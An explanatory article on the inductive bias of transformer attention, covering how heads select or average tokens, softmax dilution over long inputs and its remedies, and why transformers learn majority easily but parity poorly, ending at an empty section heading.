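# The Inductive Bias of Attention: What Transformers Learn Easily and What They Learn Badly

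## How attention works and what an inductive bias is

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text, and passes information between them through an operation called attention. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most leading models of language, images and speech now use it. In attention, each item receives a weighted average of vectors computed from the items around it.

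The inductive bias of attention is its tendency to favour some solutions over others during training. Training finds some algorithms built from weighted averages quickly and reliably, but it finds others slowly, only with help, or never, even where a person can write down weights that would implement them. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, trained small transformers to decide whether most digits in a binary string are ones, and the best of them still answered correctly on strings eight times longer than any in training. Similar networks never learned parity, which asks whether the number of ones is odd or even.

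### Tokens, layers and heads

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns a learned vector to each. In the original transformer these vectors had 512 components. The vector at each position passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

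Each layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP transforms each position's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. It applies a linear map, then a simple nonlinear function, such as one that sets negative numbers to zero, and then a second linear map. Because the MLP has no access to other positions, the model needs attention to compute anything that depends on two or more tokens.

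The attention part consists of several heads working side by side. A head multiplies the residual-stream vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives that position a query, a key and a value. Take a destination position d, where the head will add its output, and a source position s, from which information may come. The score of the pair is the dot product of d's query with s's key, divided by the square root of the number of components in the key. The division stops scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

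A(d,s) = exp(score(d,s)) / Σₛ′ exp(score(d,s′))

The head's output at d is the average of the value vectors v(s) under these weights:

output(d) = Σₛ A(d,s) · v(s)

A final learned matrix maps this average back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the result to the vector at d. In a model that predicts the next token, d can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A causal mask enforces this by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which makes its weight exactly zero.

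Suppose three tokens are visible from d and have scores 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which sum to 9.39, so the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), the output is 0.79 × (1, 0) + 0.11 × (0, 1) + 0.11 × (0, 1), or about (0.79, 0.21) with unrounded weights.

Changing the scores changes what the head computes. If all three scores are equal, the output is (0.33, 0.67), the share of each kind of token. This is called uniform attention. If the first score is 5 instead of 2, the output is (0.99, 0.01), almost a copy of the first value. Theorists often study the limiting case, hard attention, in which the highest-scoring token gets all the weight.

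### Two circuits in one head

Elhage and colleagues divide an attention head into two parts. The query-key circuit determines which tokens get weight, and the output-value circuit determines what the head reads from a token and adds at the destination. To show that the two are separable, they propose running a model once and recording all its attention weights, then running it again with those weights frozen. In the simplified models they study, which have attention layers but no MLPs, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, so all the nonlinearity comes from computing the attention weights.

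This separation can cause errors. Suppose a head in a one-layer model gives weight to an earlier "keep" when it reaches "in" or "at". The head should raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". But it takes the same information from "keep" in both cases, because the current word affects only how much weight "keep" receives. A head that promotes both correct phrases must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this type in their one-layer models. They expect such errors to be partly hidden in larger models, where other components can compensate.

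### What follows from taking averages

Attention weights are positive and sum to one, so a head's output always lies among the values it averages. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (Mijangos, Gutierrez-Vasques and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines an attention layer as an expected value over a probability distribution. Averaging captures proportions more easily than absolute numbers. For example, under uniform attention, five marked tokens out of ten give the same output as fifty out of a hundred.

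An exponential is also never zero, so every visible token keeps some weight. In the example above, a lead of 2 in the score gave the first token 79 per cent of the weight against two competitors. Against 99 competitors, the same lead gives it 7 per cent. A head that isolates one token on short inputs can therefore fail to do so on long ones unless the scores move further apart. Vaswani and colleagues noted from the start that averaging blurs information from different positions, and they used several heads per layer (eight in their main model) to counteract this.

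Attention scores tokens in pairs, so the score between s and d depends on the vectors at those two positions, and a third token can affect the weight only through the softmax denominator. If a task depends on a relation among three tokens, either an earlier layer has to combine two of them first, or several heads have to move the information to one position for an MLP to combine.

Speed was one of the original arguments for attention. A recurrent network processes tokens one after another, so its number of sequential steps grows with the input, whereas an attention layer connects all positions in a constant number of steps. But the number of layers also stays the same whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. A procedure that updates a running result token by token, as a person does when adding a column of figures, does not directly fit a fixed number of layers, so the network needs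 a parallel way to compute the same answer.

### Where order comes from

A head's output is a weighted sum of values, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Without a mask or any position information, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" produce the same three vectors in a different order. Transformers therefore need a position encoding. Vaswani and colleagues added a pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Many later models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, use rotary encoding, which *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) describes as the dominant approach. It rotates every query and key by angles proportional to their positions. The rotations affect the dot product only through their difference, so the score depends on the content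 of the two tokens and the distance between them.

The causal mask also lets a model infer position, even without positional encodings. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) conjectured that the mask might let a model work out how many tokens precede each position. For example, if the value is 1 at the first token and 0 everywhere else, uniform attention at position t returns 1/t. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that the first layer can recover absolute positions and that later layers can turn them into relative distances.

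Some of this happens before any training. Neighbouring positions average over nearly the same set of tokens, so their vectors are similar. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, measured how often a position's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier positions. In networks with random weights, the figure was about 50 per cent for the raw token vectors, which is chance, and 97 to 99 per cent after one attention layer.

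With rotary encoding, attention weights still depend on absolute position even if the scores do not, because the softmax denominator has ten terms at the tenth token and a hundred at the hundredth. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured this effect in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* Most of the effect occurred within the first 25 tokens. At the first five positions, the causal mask accounted for between 49 per cent (Mistral) and 80 per cent (Qwen) of the effect, and the rest came through the residual stream.

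### Inductive bias and its sources

Any finite set of examples is consistent with many rules. Suppose that every training string beginning with 1 has more ones than zeros, and every string beginning with 0 has more zeros than ones. The rules "copy the first digit" and "report the majority" then fit the training data equally well, but they give different answers on 10000. A trained network's answer there depends on its inductive bias. Tom Mitchell defined this in 1980, in a passage quoted by Gordon and desJardins, as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a prior over functions, meaning that some functions are more likely than others before any data arrive.

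Papers define "inductive bias" differently. *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones* (2025) uses the term only for the architecture's influence and calls the optimiser's influence "implicit bias". Singh, Misra and Orvieto (2026), in *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias*, include both influences. The broader sense is easier to apply to trained models, which show only the combined effect of the two.

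Teney and colleagues tested how much the architecture contributes to inductive bias by changing two parts of it. They replaced softmax and the MLP's activation function with adjustable curves, tuned the curves for one task on held-out data, froze them, and trained new networks from scratch. On four-digit addition and nested modular arithmetic, the altered networks learned two to three times faster than standard transformers. Few of the gains carried over to other algorithmic tasks, where many altered networks did worse than standard ones. On natural language and code, the improvements were small but transferred better. The choice of softmax evidently affects how transformers learn, though some of the effect may come from the MLP's curve.

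Singh and colleagues separate architecture from optimisation more cleanly. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113 and changed where in the network a normalisation step rescales vectors to a standard size. This doesn't change the network's capacity, but it strongly affected how long the network took to get from memorised answers to the general rule. The optimiser's settings also strongly affected this time, which was shorter with a higher learning rate or stronger weight decay, a pressure towards small weights. The network reached the same kind of solution with each of the three main placements of the normalisation step and without the step, so these changes mostly affected the timing. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) makes the stronger argument that the optimiser can also determine which solution training reaches, because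 a neural network's loss has many minima.

A network's inductive bias depends on its initial weights as well as its architecture. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) used meta-learning, which searches for starting weights from which a network learns a given family of tasks well. These weights greatly reduced the differences between architectures and sometimes removed them. A preference that seems to come from attention may therefore depend on starting from the usual random weights. Architecture still mattered, since architectures that did well without meta-learning tended to respond better to it.

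Data are an awkward fourth source, because bias is usually defined as whatever remains once the data are fixed. But the data determine which rules fit equally well. A few training strings like 10000 would break the tie between the first-digit and majority rules, and the network's preference between them would then matter much less.

### What a network can compute and what it learns

Expressivity concerns which functions a network can compute with some setting of its weights, and learnability concerns which of those functions training finds from a realistic amount of data. The two can differ even on simple tasks. Altabaa and colleagues gave small transformers a list of the connections in a graph, followed by a pair of points, and asked whether the pair was on the list. Four of the six expressivity theories they compared classify this task as easy, but the networks failed to learn it from the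 final yes-or-no answer alone. They could learn it when the training signal covered every connection in the list. Suitable weights therefore existed, but the final answer gave training too little information to find them.

This explains why, in their results, theories were right much more often when they predicted that a task was hard than when they predicted that it was easy. A prediction of "easy" often relies on weights that someone constructed by hand, and gradient descent may never come near them. Even a correct prediction of "hard" may be right for the wrong reason. On parity, the networks could not fit even their training examples, which suggests that optimisation failed, whereas several of the theories that predicted the failure attribute it to limited expressivity.

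### Small models and single passes

Most evidence about learnability comes from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, because the experimenter knows the correct rule, can generate unlimited examples of any length, and can repeat every training run. For their tests on longer inputs, Altabaa and colleagues trained 27 combinations of model size and position encoding on each task, with five random starts for each combination. Small networks are also the only ones anyone can fully reverse-engineer, and even that is laborious. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention layers, while GPT-3 has 96. Even in models that small, the full table for one head's output-value circuit has 2.5 billion entries when the vocabulary is 50,000 tokens.

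Results from small networks may not hold for large language models. In the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, small transformers learned to report the majority and to retrieve an item by its index at every size tested. Pretrained models, answering without intermediate reasoning, failed at both tasks as inputs grew, but they handled the list of connections, where the small networks had failed. Tokenisation, training data and the mixture of tasks in training probably all contribute to these differences, but nobody has yet separated their effects.

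Most of the theory describes a single pass through the network, in which a fixed number of layers must produce the answer. A model that writes out intermediate steps is not limited in this way, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so the number of sequential steps grows with the length of the text. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the same tasks at lengths up to 128. The exceptions were binary addition, one variant of retrieval by index, and a bracket-matching task, where Altabaa and colleagues suspect their unusual answer format caused the failure.

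## Picking out a few relevant tokens

In many tasks, the answer depends on only one or a few of many tokens. The answer to a question about a long document may depend on a single name, and the sentiment of a review may depend on a single adjective. The model has to learn how to find the relevant token, whose position varies between inputs, and what information to take from it. An attention head has a circuit suited to each part of the task. The query-key circuit can find the token at any position, and the output-value circuit can extract the information.

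Marion, Biau and colleagues (2024), in *Attention layers provably solve single-location regression*, reduce the task to its simplest form. Each input is a sequence of L random vectors. All but one have mean zero. The exception, at a random position J, has a mean that points in a hidden direction k\*, and the target is its component along a second hidden direction v\*:

Y = X_J · v\* + noise

A linear model with its own coefficients for every position does badly here. Its coefficients can't change with the relevant position, so it has to spread them over all positions. With ten equally likely positions and a variance of 1/2 for the relevant token, the paper's formula implies that the best linear model captures only about 5 per cent of the explainable variation. As L grows, its performance approaches that of always predicting zero. A predictor that scores tokens along k\* and reads them along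 v\* approaches the lowest possible error, provided the vectors have many more dimensions than the sequence has tokens.

Gradient descent can find both directions, but the proof relies on simplifications. It replaces softmax with an S-shaped function applied to each token separately, and it uses the exact expected loss instead of a sample. It also assumes that training starts at right angles to certain unknown directions, which would require already knowing the answer. In simulations, training also succeeded from ordinary random starts, as long as the S-curve gradually became less steep, and a full transformer layer learned the same two directions. The reading direction settled much sooner than the scoring direction.

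### How much data selection takes

A longer context offers more wrong tokens to choose from, so one might expect the amount of training data to grow in step with it. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, proved that it need only grow with the logarithm of the context length T. They bound the number of functions that a head with limited weights can compute, counting two functions as the same if they agree to within ε on all m training sequences:

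log(number of functions) ≲ (C/ε²) · log(mT)

Here C depends on the width of the vectors and the size of the weights, but not on T. Learning takes fewer examples when the set of possible functions is smaller. T has such a weak effect because softmax limits how much the head's output can change to at most a constant times the largest change in any one score. A sum over all T tokens would have introduced a factor of T.

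This result matters because heads with small weights can compute useful functions. Edelman and colleagues show this by constructing heads that attend to s chosen positions, followed by an MLP that computes any function of those s bits. They call this bias towards functions of a few inputs sparse variable creation. For an arbitrary function, the MLP's weights grow roughly as 2ˢ, so the construction is practical only for small s. The bound also weakens if the model learns a separate vector for each position, and may then grow in proportion to T.

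To test the prediction, Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on a three-way AND, where the label for a string of T random bits is 1 only if the bits at three hidden positions are all 1. With T = 400, there are about 10.6 million possible triples. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit of information, so no learner could reliably identify the triple from fewer than 24 examples. In the runs they show, the transformer overfitted on 100 examples and found the rule with 200. As T increased, the number of examples needed grew more slowly than T. That fits the theory, which guarantees that a small-weight solution that fits enough data will generalise, but not that gradient descent will find one.

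### What training does to the scores

If attending to one token lowers the loss, raising that token's score relative to the others always lowers it a little more, because softmax never gives one token all the attention. There is therefore no finite size at which the model's weights should stop growing, and in real models they do keep growing. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) examined 104 checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters, and found that the overall size (norm) of its weights rose with the square root of the number of training steps. The paper suggests a more general cause than attention, which is how a transformer's output scales when all its weights are scaled.

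If every weight in a network grows by the same large factor, softmax approaches hard attention, in which tokens tied for the highest score share the attention equally. Merrill and colleagues call this limit a saturated network. To test how close real models come to it, they multiplied all the weights of several pretrained models by 1,000 and compared the internal vectors before and after. In the final layer, the cosine similarity was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa. For most untrained networks it was near zero. Small language models they trained themselves reached 1.00, and the heads in these models fell into two main groups, one attending to about one position and the other spreading its attention over about 41, the average number of visible tokens. Because equal scores remain equal however large the multiplier, weight growth favours averaging as well as selection.

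Growth alone doesn't determine which token a head selects. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied this in a single attention layer with a fixed readout vector v and a trainable query p. Let kᵢₜ be the key of token t in training sequence i, and let αᵢ be the token to select in that sequence. The margin problem is to find the shortest p such that

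p · (kᵢ,αᵢ − kᵢₜ) ≥ 1 for every sequence i and every other token t

The problem is to find the smallest query that scores the selected token at least 1 above every other token. Support vector machines, a classical method for separating two classes with the widest possible gap, solve a problem of the same form. In one of the paper's examples, the relevant token has the key (−0.1, 1) and the others have keys (0, 0) and (1, 0). The solution points along (−0.1, 1). It scores the relevant token exactly 1 above the token at (0, 0) and about 1.1 above the one at (1, 0), so only the token at (0, 0) constrains the solution. Gradient descent moves toward the same direction because the attention weight on each of the other tokens shrinks exponentially with its gap from the relevant token. As the query p grows, nearly all the remaining error comes from the token with the smallest gap.

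A token's score is Y(v · x), where Y is the label (+1 or −1) and x is the token's vector, and the best token in a sequence is the one with the highest score. The theory requires a smooth loss that always falls as the prediction improves. If all the other tokens in a sequence also share the same lower score, the norm of p grows without limit. But Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that p reaches the right direction from any starting point only when there is a single training sequence, and they show that this restriction is necessary under their assumptions. In general, training is guaranteed to converge to a margin solution only if it starts near that solution, and the token it selects may score higher than its closest competitors but lower than another token in the sequence.

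Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, obtain a global guarantee by adding assumptions. They keep the assumption that distractors are equally unhelpful, start from small weights, use gradient steps of constant length, and require the tokens to be nearly orthogonal. The distance to the max-margin direction then shrinks at least as fast as t^(−3/4) after t steps, whatever the initial direction, and the relevant token's weight approaches 1 exponentially fast. Near-orthogonality is a strong assumption. In their Gaussian example, the number of dimensions that guarantees it is on the order of n²T² for n sequences of T tokens. For 100 sequences of ten tokens, that is about a million dimensions, while real models have thousands. They also prove convergence when the readout is trained together with the attention weights instead of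 being fixed, but at the much slower rate of 1/log t.

These theorems describe a tendency, and the evidence that it holds in larger models is mostly qualitative. When Tarzanagh and colleagues trained an image transformer for 400 epochs, its attention concentrated on fewer and fewer patches as the last layer's query-key weights grew.

When there are several groups of relevant tokens, the heads also have to divide the groups among themselves. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) trained transformers on generated sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve, split into three groups of four with unequal influence. All three heads first attended to the most influential group (by step 60 in the run shown). By step 300 one head had shifted to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to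 a different group. Models trained on less data completed fewer of these stages. A model trained on 600 samples gave the third group almost no weight, even after it had begun to overfit.

### The price of softmax

Suppose a head should keep 0.9 of its weight on one token while m distractors all have the same lower score. If the gap is g, the token's weight is eᵍ/(eᵍ + m), and setting this to 0.9 gives

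g = ln(9m)

The gap must be about 6.8 for 100 distractors and 11.4 for 10,000. It grows only logarithmically with the number of distractors, so it is achievable if training includes long inputs. But a head trained only on sequences of 16 items needs a gap of just 4.9, which gives the token only 12 per cent of the weight among 1,024 items.

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest of up to 16 items. The head focused cleanly on the maximum at the trained sizes, but its weights drifted towards uniform as they repeatedly doubled the number of items. They also prove that this dispersion, which other papers call dilution or fading, is unavoidable in a transformer with a finite vocabulary and fixed weights. The attention scores in such a model all lie within a fixed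 range δ, so no token among n can get more than e^δ/n of the weight.

The bound limits the typical head, whose δ is too small to keep attention sharp over very long inputs. In Gemma 2B, δ averaged 5.69 across heads on about 4,000 tokens of code. A head with that spread could keep 0.9 of its weight on one token against at most 33 distractors, and with 4,000 visible tokens it could give none of them more than 7 per cent. A few heads can stay sharp over much longer inputs, since the widest spread in the model was 14.78, enough for about 290,000 distractors.

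The theory of ever-growing gaps describes the limit of endless training on data that the model can fit perfectly, so these modest spreads need not contradict it. In practice, the gradient fades once a head is sharp, and weight growth levelled off in a simulation by Tarzanagh and colleagues that used an ordinary constant step size. Veličković and colleagues add that noisy labels discourage very large weights. One can't simply switch a trained model to hard attention, because sometimes the wrong token has the top score, and hard attention would then discard the right one altogether.

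### Remedies for dilution

Since the required gap grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, one remedy is to multiply the scores by that logarithm. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses the factor s · ln n, where n is the number of visible tokens and s a learned constant. A token that leads all others by g then gets the weight

n^(sg) / (n^(sg) + n − 1)

which approaches 1 as n grows, provided sg is greater than 1. With s = 0.5 and a lead of 3, the weight is 0.91 among 100 tokens and 0.99 among 10,000. Models trained with this change from the start generalised better to long inputs, and swapping it into a finished model brought a smaller gain.

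How much logarithmic scaling helps depends on whether dilution was the problem. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a query, using collections of 256 documents. On MS MARCO, a set of web search queries, its first answer was correct 95.8 per cent of the time with 500 documents and 0.2 per cent with 10,000, or about a million tokens. In one middle layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present but diluted. Logarithmic scaling, combined with a step that limits attention to fewer documents in the intermediate layers, raised accuracy to 20.0 per cent. A conventional retriever, which compares one vector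 per document with the query and so avoids dilution from a softmax over the collection, scored 20.2 per cent. The remaining errors probably come from the difficulty of telling the right document from 10,000 candidates that include many near misses.

*Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) reports a similar contrast at 16,000 tokens. Logarithmic scaling raised accuracy from 99 to 100 per cent when the model had to find one planted item, and from 92 to 98 per cent when there were several similar keys. Accuracy rose only from 17 to 19 per cent when the model had to follow a variable through a chain of assignments, which requires a multi-step procedure that sharper attention doesn't supply.

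Another approach replaces softmax with a function that can assign weights of exactly zero, which removes distractors from the sum. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) tests a version whose sharpness adapts to the input length. At 256 times the training length, it recalled stored items with 96.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.2 per cent for softmax. Scaled softmax performed poorly on that task at extreme lengths. The sparse version also found the maximum of 4,096 items more than 60 per cent of the time, far more often than softmax or the adjustable temperature that Veličković and colleagues had proposed.

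Researchers disagree on how fast the scores should grow, with proposals ranging from √(log n) to (log n)². *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the answer depends on how many tokens score just below the top one as the input grows. Too little scaling fails to separate these tokens from the top one, and too much concentrates attention on very few tokens. Heads also differ in how sharply they need to focus, so a single factor for the whole model is at best a compromise between heads that select a few tokens and heads that average over many. *AdaRoPE* (2026) therefore gives each head its own scaling.

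### When no single token is a clue

The hidden AND is an easy selection task because each relevant bit is informative by itself. If one of the three bits is 1, the chance that the label is 1 rises from 1/8 to 1/4. Early in training, a head can therefore lower the loss by attending slightly more to any one of them. In sparse parity, by contrast, the label is the parity of a hidden subset of k bits, and knowing fewer than k of them leaves the label equally likely to be 0 or 1. Edelman and colleagues found that transformers could still learn the parity of 3 hidden bits among up to 20. Accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and then jumped to 100%.

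*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) compared transformers with plain MLPs on a harder version of the parity task, where the hidden subset contains half of the d bits. (Parity over all the bits leaves nothing to select and raises different problems.) Each network had three layers or blocks and trained for up to 10,000 steps on batches of 256, drawn either from a fixed set of examples or fresh at every step. With 8,000 fixed examples, both reliably learned the rule up to d = 16. With 80,000, the MLP learned it up to d = 22, while the transformer did worse than it had with 8,000. With fresh examples, the transformer solved d = 8, reached 79 per cent at d = 10 and stayed at chance from d = 12 upwards.

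The transformer's accuracy at d = 18 shows what went wrong. The scaled budget sets the number of training steps at 1.25 times the number of examples.

| Training examples | 10,000 steps: train | 10,000 steps: test | Scaled budget: train | Scaled budget: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3% | 53.7% | 81.7% | 49.4% |
| 8,000 | 88.9% | 75.7% | 86.7% | 70.5% |
| 24,000 | 59.4% | 54.9% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
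| 80,000 | 50.6% | 50.1% | 100% | 100% |

In 10,000 steps, the transformer memorised small training sets but could not fit large ones. A longer run on 80,000 examples solved the task completely. More data slowed learning without lowering the accuracy the model could eventually reach. The two budgets are identical for 8,000 examples, so the five-point difference between the test scores in that row gives an idea of the noise in these figures.

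Paren argues that some slowdown persists even with the scaled budget. At d = 22, training accuracy was 90 per cent with 24,000 examples and 77 per cent with 240,000, even though the larger set was trained for ten times as many steps. This evidence is weaker, because the smaller set is easier to memorise, which inflates its training accuracy. Test accuracy rose from 60 per cent with the smaller set to 70 per cent with the larger one.

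Noise reversed the ranking in some settings. When the hidden rule matched the label in only 60 to 90 per cent of training examples, the MLP often memorised the wrong labels, while the transformer was more likely to ignore them and learn the rule. Noise reduced the transformer's accuracy less than the MLP's, but increasing the size of the parity reduced it more. Another dataset combined five parities, from an easy one over 4 bits that matched the label 60 per cent of the time to a hard one over 12 bits that always matched it. With 8,000 examples, a small transformer reached nearly 78 per cent accuracy, far above the best MLP, but the MLPs overtook it when given more data.

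The comparison is uneven because, at the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP, and the two networks used different learning rates and regularisation. But size can't explain the transformer's difficulty with large parities. The smallest MLP, with 2,000 parameters, learned parities of up to 18 bits from fresh examples, while the smallest transformer, with 40,000, struggled with 8 bits. Paren tentatively suggests that attention can locate the relevant bits quickly only when the gradient signal is clear enough, and that more varied data make this signal noisier. Nobody has yet measured the gradients to check this.

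## Majority and parity

A head that picks out one token needs very uneven attention weights, while a head that counts needs equal weights. If each 1 in a bit string has the value 1 and each 0 has the value 0, uniform attention outputs the fraction of 1s. That fraction and the string's length determine whether most bits are 1 (majority) and whether the number of 1s is odd (parity). Transformers learn majority easily, but they learn parity only on short strings, if at all.

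Take a string of 100 bits. For majority, the network has to separate 0.50 from 0.51. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, give a test that one head in one layer can compute:

(x₁ + … + xₙ)/n − 1/(2n) − 1/2 > 0

Uniform attention supplies the first term, and the position encoding supplies the rest. With 51 ones the left side is 0.005, and with 50 it is −0.005. Every other count is further from the threshold.

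For parity over 100 bits, the answer has to be "even" at 0.50, "odd" at 0.51, "even" at 0.52 and so on, changing 100 times between 0 and 1. If an MLP outputs +1 for even and −1 for odd, its output has to move by 2 each time its input moves by 0.01, which requires a slope of 200 and 99 reversals of direction. At 1,000 bits, it needs a slope of 2,000 and 999 reversals. A piecewise-linear MLP has a fixed number of pieces, so no single MLP of this kind can compute parity at every length.

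### Average sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function f at a string x is the number of bits whose flipping would change f(x). Average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all strings of length n:

as(f) = (1/2ⁿ) · Σₓ sensitivity of f at x

Divided by n, it gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random string changes the answer.

Parity has an average sensitivity of n, the maximum, because every flip changes the answer. Copying the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1. Majority is sensitive only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. In a 100-bit string with 50 ones, flipping any of the 50 zeros changes the answer, and in a string with 51 ones, flipping any of the ones does. All other strings have sensitivity zero. About 8.0 per cent of strings have 50 ones and 7.8 per cent have 51, so the average sensitivity is 0.080 × 50 + 0.078 × 51, or about 8.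 In general, the average sensitivity of majority grows with the square root of n.

Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that no one-layer transformer can have an average sensitivity much above √n, which rules out parity. In a single layer, each term in a head's weighted sum depends on one input bit (and on the last bit, where the head writes its output), so the head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the bits. The MLP and the final readout amount to a fixed number of polynomial inequalities in those functions. An earlier theorem limits the average sensitivity of such inequalities to √n times a power of log n, a limit that majority nearly reaches.

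A second layer removes the obstacle in principle. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin use an old trick to build parity out of majorities. The construction ignores the 0s and marks each 1 for which the 1s up to and including it outnumber the 1s after it. The number of 1s is odd exactly when more than half of them are marked. With four 1s, the third and fourth are marked, which is only half. With five, the third, fourth and fifth are marked, which is a majority. Each of the two nested majorities contributes a sensitivity of about √n, and together they reach n. Transformers easily learn majority and how to compare positions, but not this combination. The existence of a short program for a task is therefore a poor guide to whether training will find that program.

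### Parity transformers built by hand

In one of the first results on parity, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) proved that transformers with hard attention cannot compute it. Fixing a small number of input bits can make the heads attend to only a few positions. The output then depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits, whereas parity depends on all of them.

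Softmax attention gives every bit some weight, so this argument does not apply to it. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote down weights for a two-layer transformer that recognises parity with perfect accuracy. Its position encoding gives token i the value i/n, so the model must know the length of the string in advance. Later constructions removed this requirement but added others, such as hard attention.

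Kozachinskiy and colleagues needed four layers to avoid all of these assumptions. If the string has S ones, two rounds of attention convert S into a set of scores that peak at position S. The position encoding stores +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones, so a head that attends to position S retrieves the parity. This works only when S is small compared with n, so the network first splits the string into interleaved parts and combines their parities at the end. It needs no layer normalisation (layer norm), the step that rescales each vector to a standard size. But its encoding of position i includes terms as large as i¹⁰, and the score at position S must exceed the others by an amount on the order of n⁶.

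These constructions prove that suitable weights exist. Chiang and Cholak tried to find such weights by training and failed. In their hand-built network, a small change to one parameter greatly increased the loss, and they suspected that this kept gradient descent from finding the solution.

### Why sensitive functions have steep minima

Hahn and Rofin proved that this fragility affects every transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs. Their argument starts from the fact that attention averages across positions. Without layer norm, flipping one bit in a string of length n changes the output at any other position by at most a constant divided by n, so if the network's weights are moderate and the string is long, a single flip changes the output only slightly.

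Layer norm can magnify this faint reaction. It subtracts the mean of a vector's components and divides by their standard deviation. If the components are almost equal, it divides by a number close to zero, and a tiny difference between two inputs becomes a large one. Hahn and Rofin measure this with a quantity they call blow-up. For each layer they take one plus the largest factor by which layer norm multiplies any position's vector, and then they multiply these numbers together. Their first result is a trade-off between weights and blow-up:

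C · E[blow-up²] ≥ as(f) / √(n log n) − H/n

Here H is the number of heads, E is the mean over random strings, and C measures the size of the network's weights and position encodings. The four-layer construction above doesn't use layer norm, but its huge position encodings would make C very large. The following table gives the main term on the right.

| Function | Average sensitivity, n = 100 | Main term, n = 100 | Average sensitivity, n = 10,000 | Main term, n = 10,000 |
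|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100 | 4.7 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Majority | 8 | 0.37 | 80 | 0.26 |
| First bit | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.003 |

The individual values matter less than how they change with length, because C can be large in any network. The requirement grows with length for parity and shrinks for the other two, so a network with fixed weights must rely on ever larger blow-up to compute parity on longer strings.

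The second result shows that this reliance makes the solution fragile. Hahn and Rofin add a random vector Δ of length ρ to the network's parameters θ and measure how much its output T changes:

sharpness = mean over x and Δ of (T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))²

A large blow-up requires some vector to have almost equal components just before layer norm. Δ also changes the bias, a learned vector added at that point. In a space of many dimensions, a random change almost never leaves the components so nearly equal. The blow-up therefore falls, and so does the average sensitivity, which then grows more slowly than n. A function with such low average sensitivity must differ from parity on a large share of strings.

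For networks that output +1 or −1 and whose width d is more than 12 times their number of layers, the theorem states that

lim(ρ→0) liminf(n→∞) sharpness ≥ liminf(n→∞) as(f)/n − (a term that shrinks exponentially with d)

For parity, the right side is close to 1, the same mean squared error as a network that always answers 0. For majority, as(f)/n tends to zero, so the theorem does not imply any steepness.

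For any given size of Δ, the change ruins parity beyond some length, but the theorem does not give that length. It explains why parity learned on short strings fails on long ones, since even a tiny deviation from the exact solution ruins parity at some length. The proof covers encoders, in which every position attends to every other, and leaves open whether the causal mask of a language model changes the result. It also describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. Steepness may not be the only obstacle, because parity, like the sparse parities of the previous section, gives no partial clues.

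### Sharpness in trained networks

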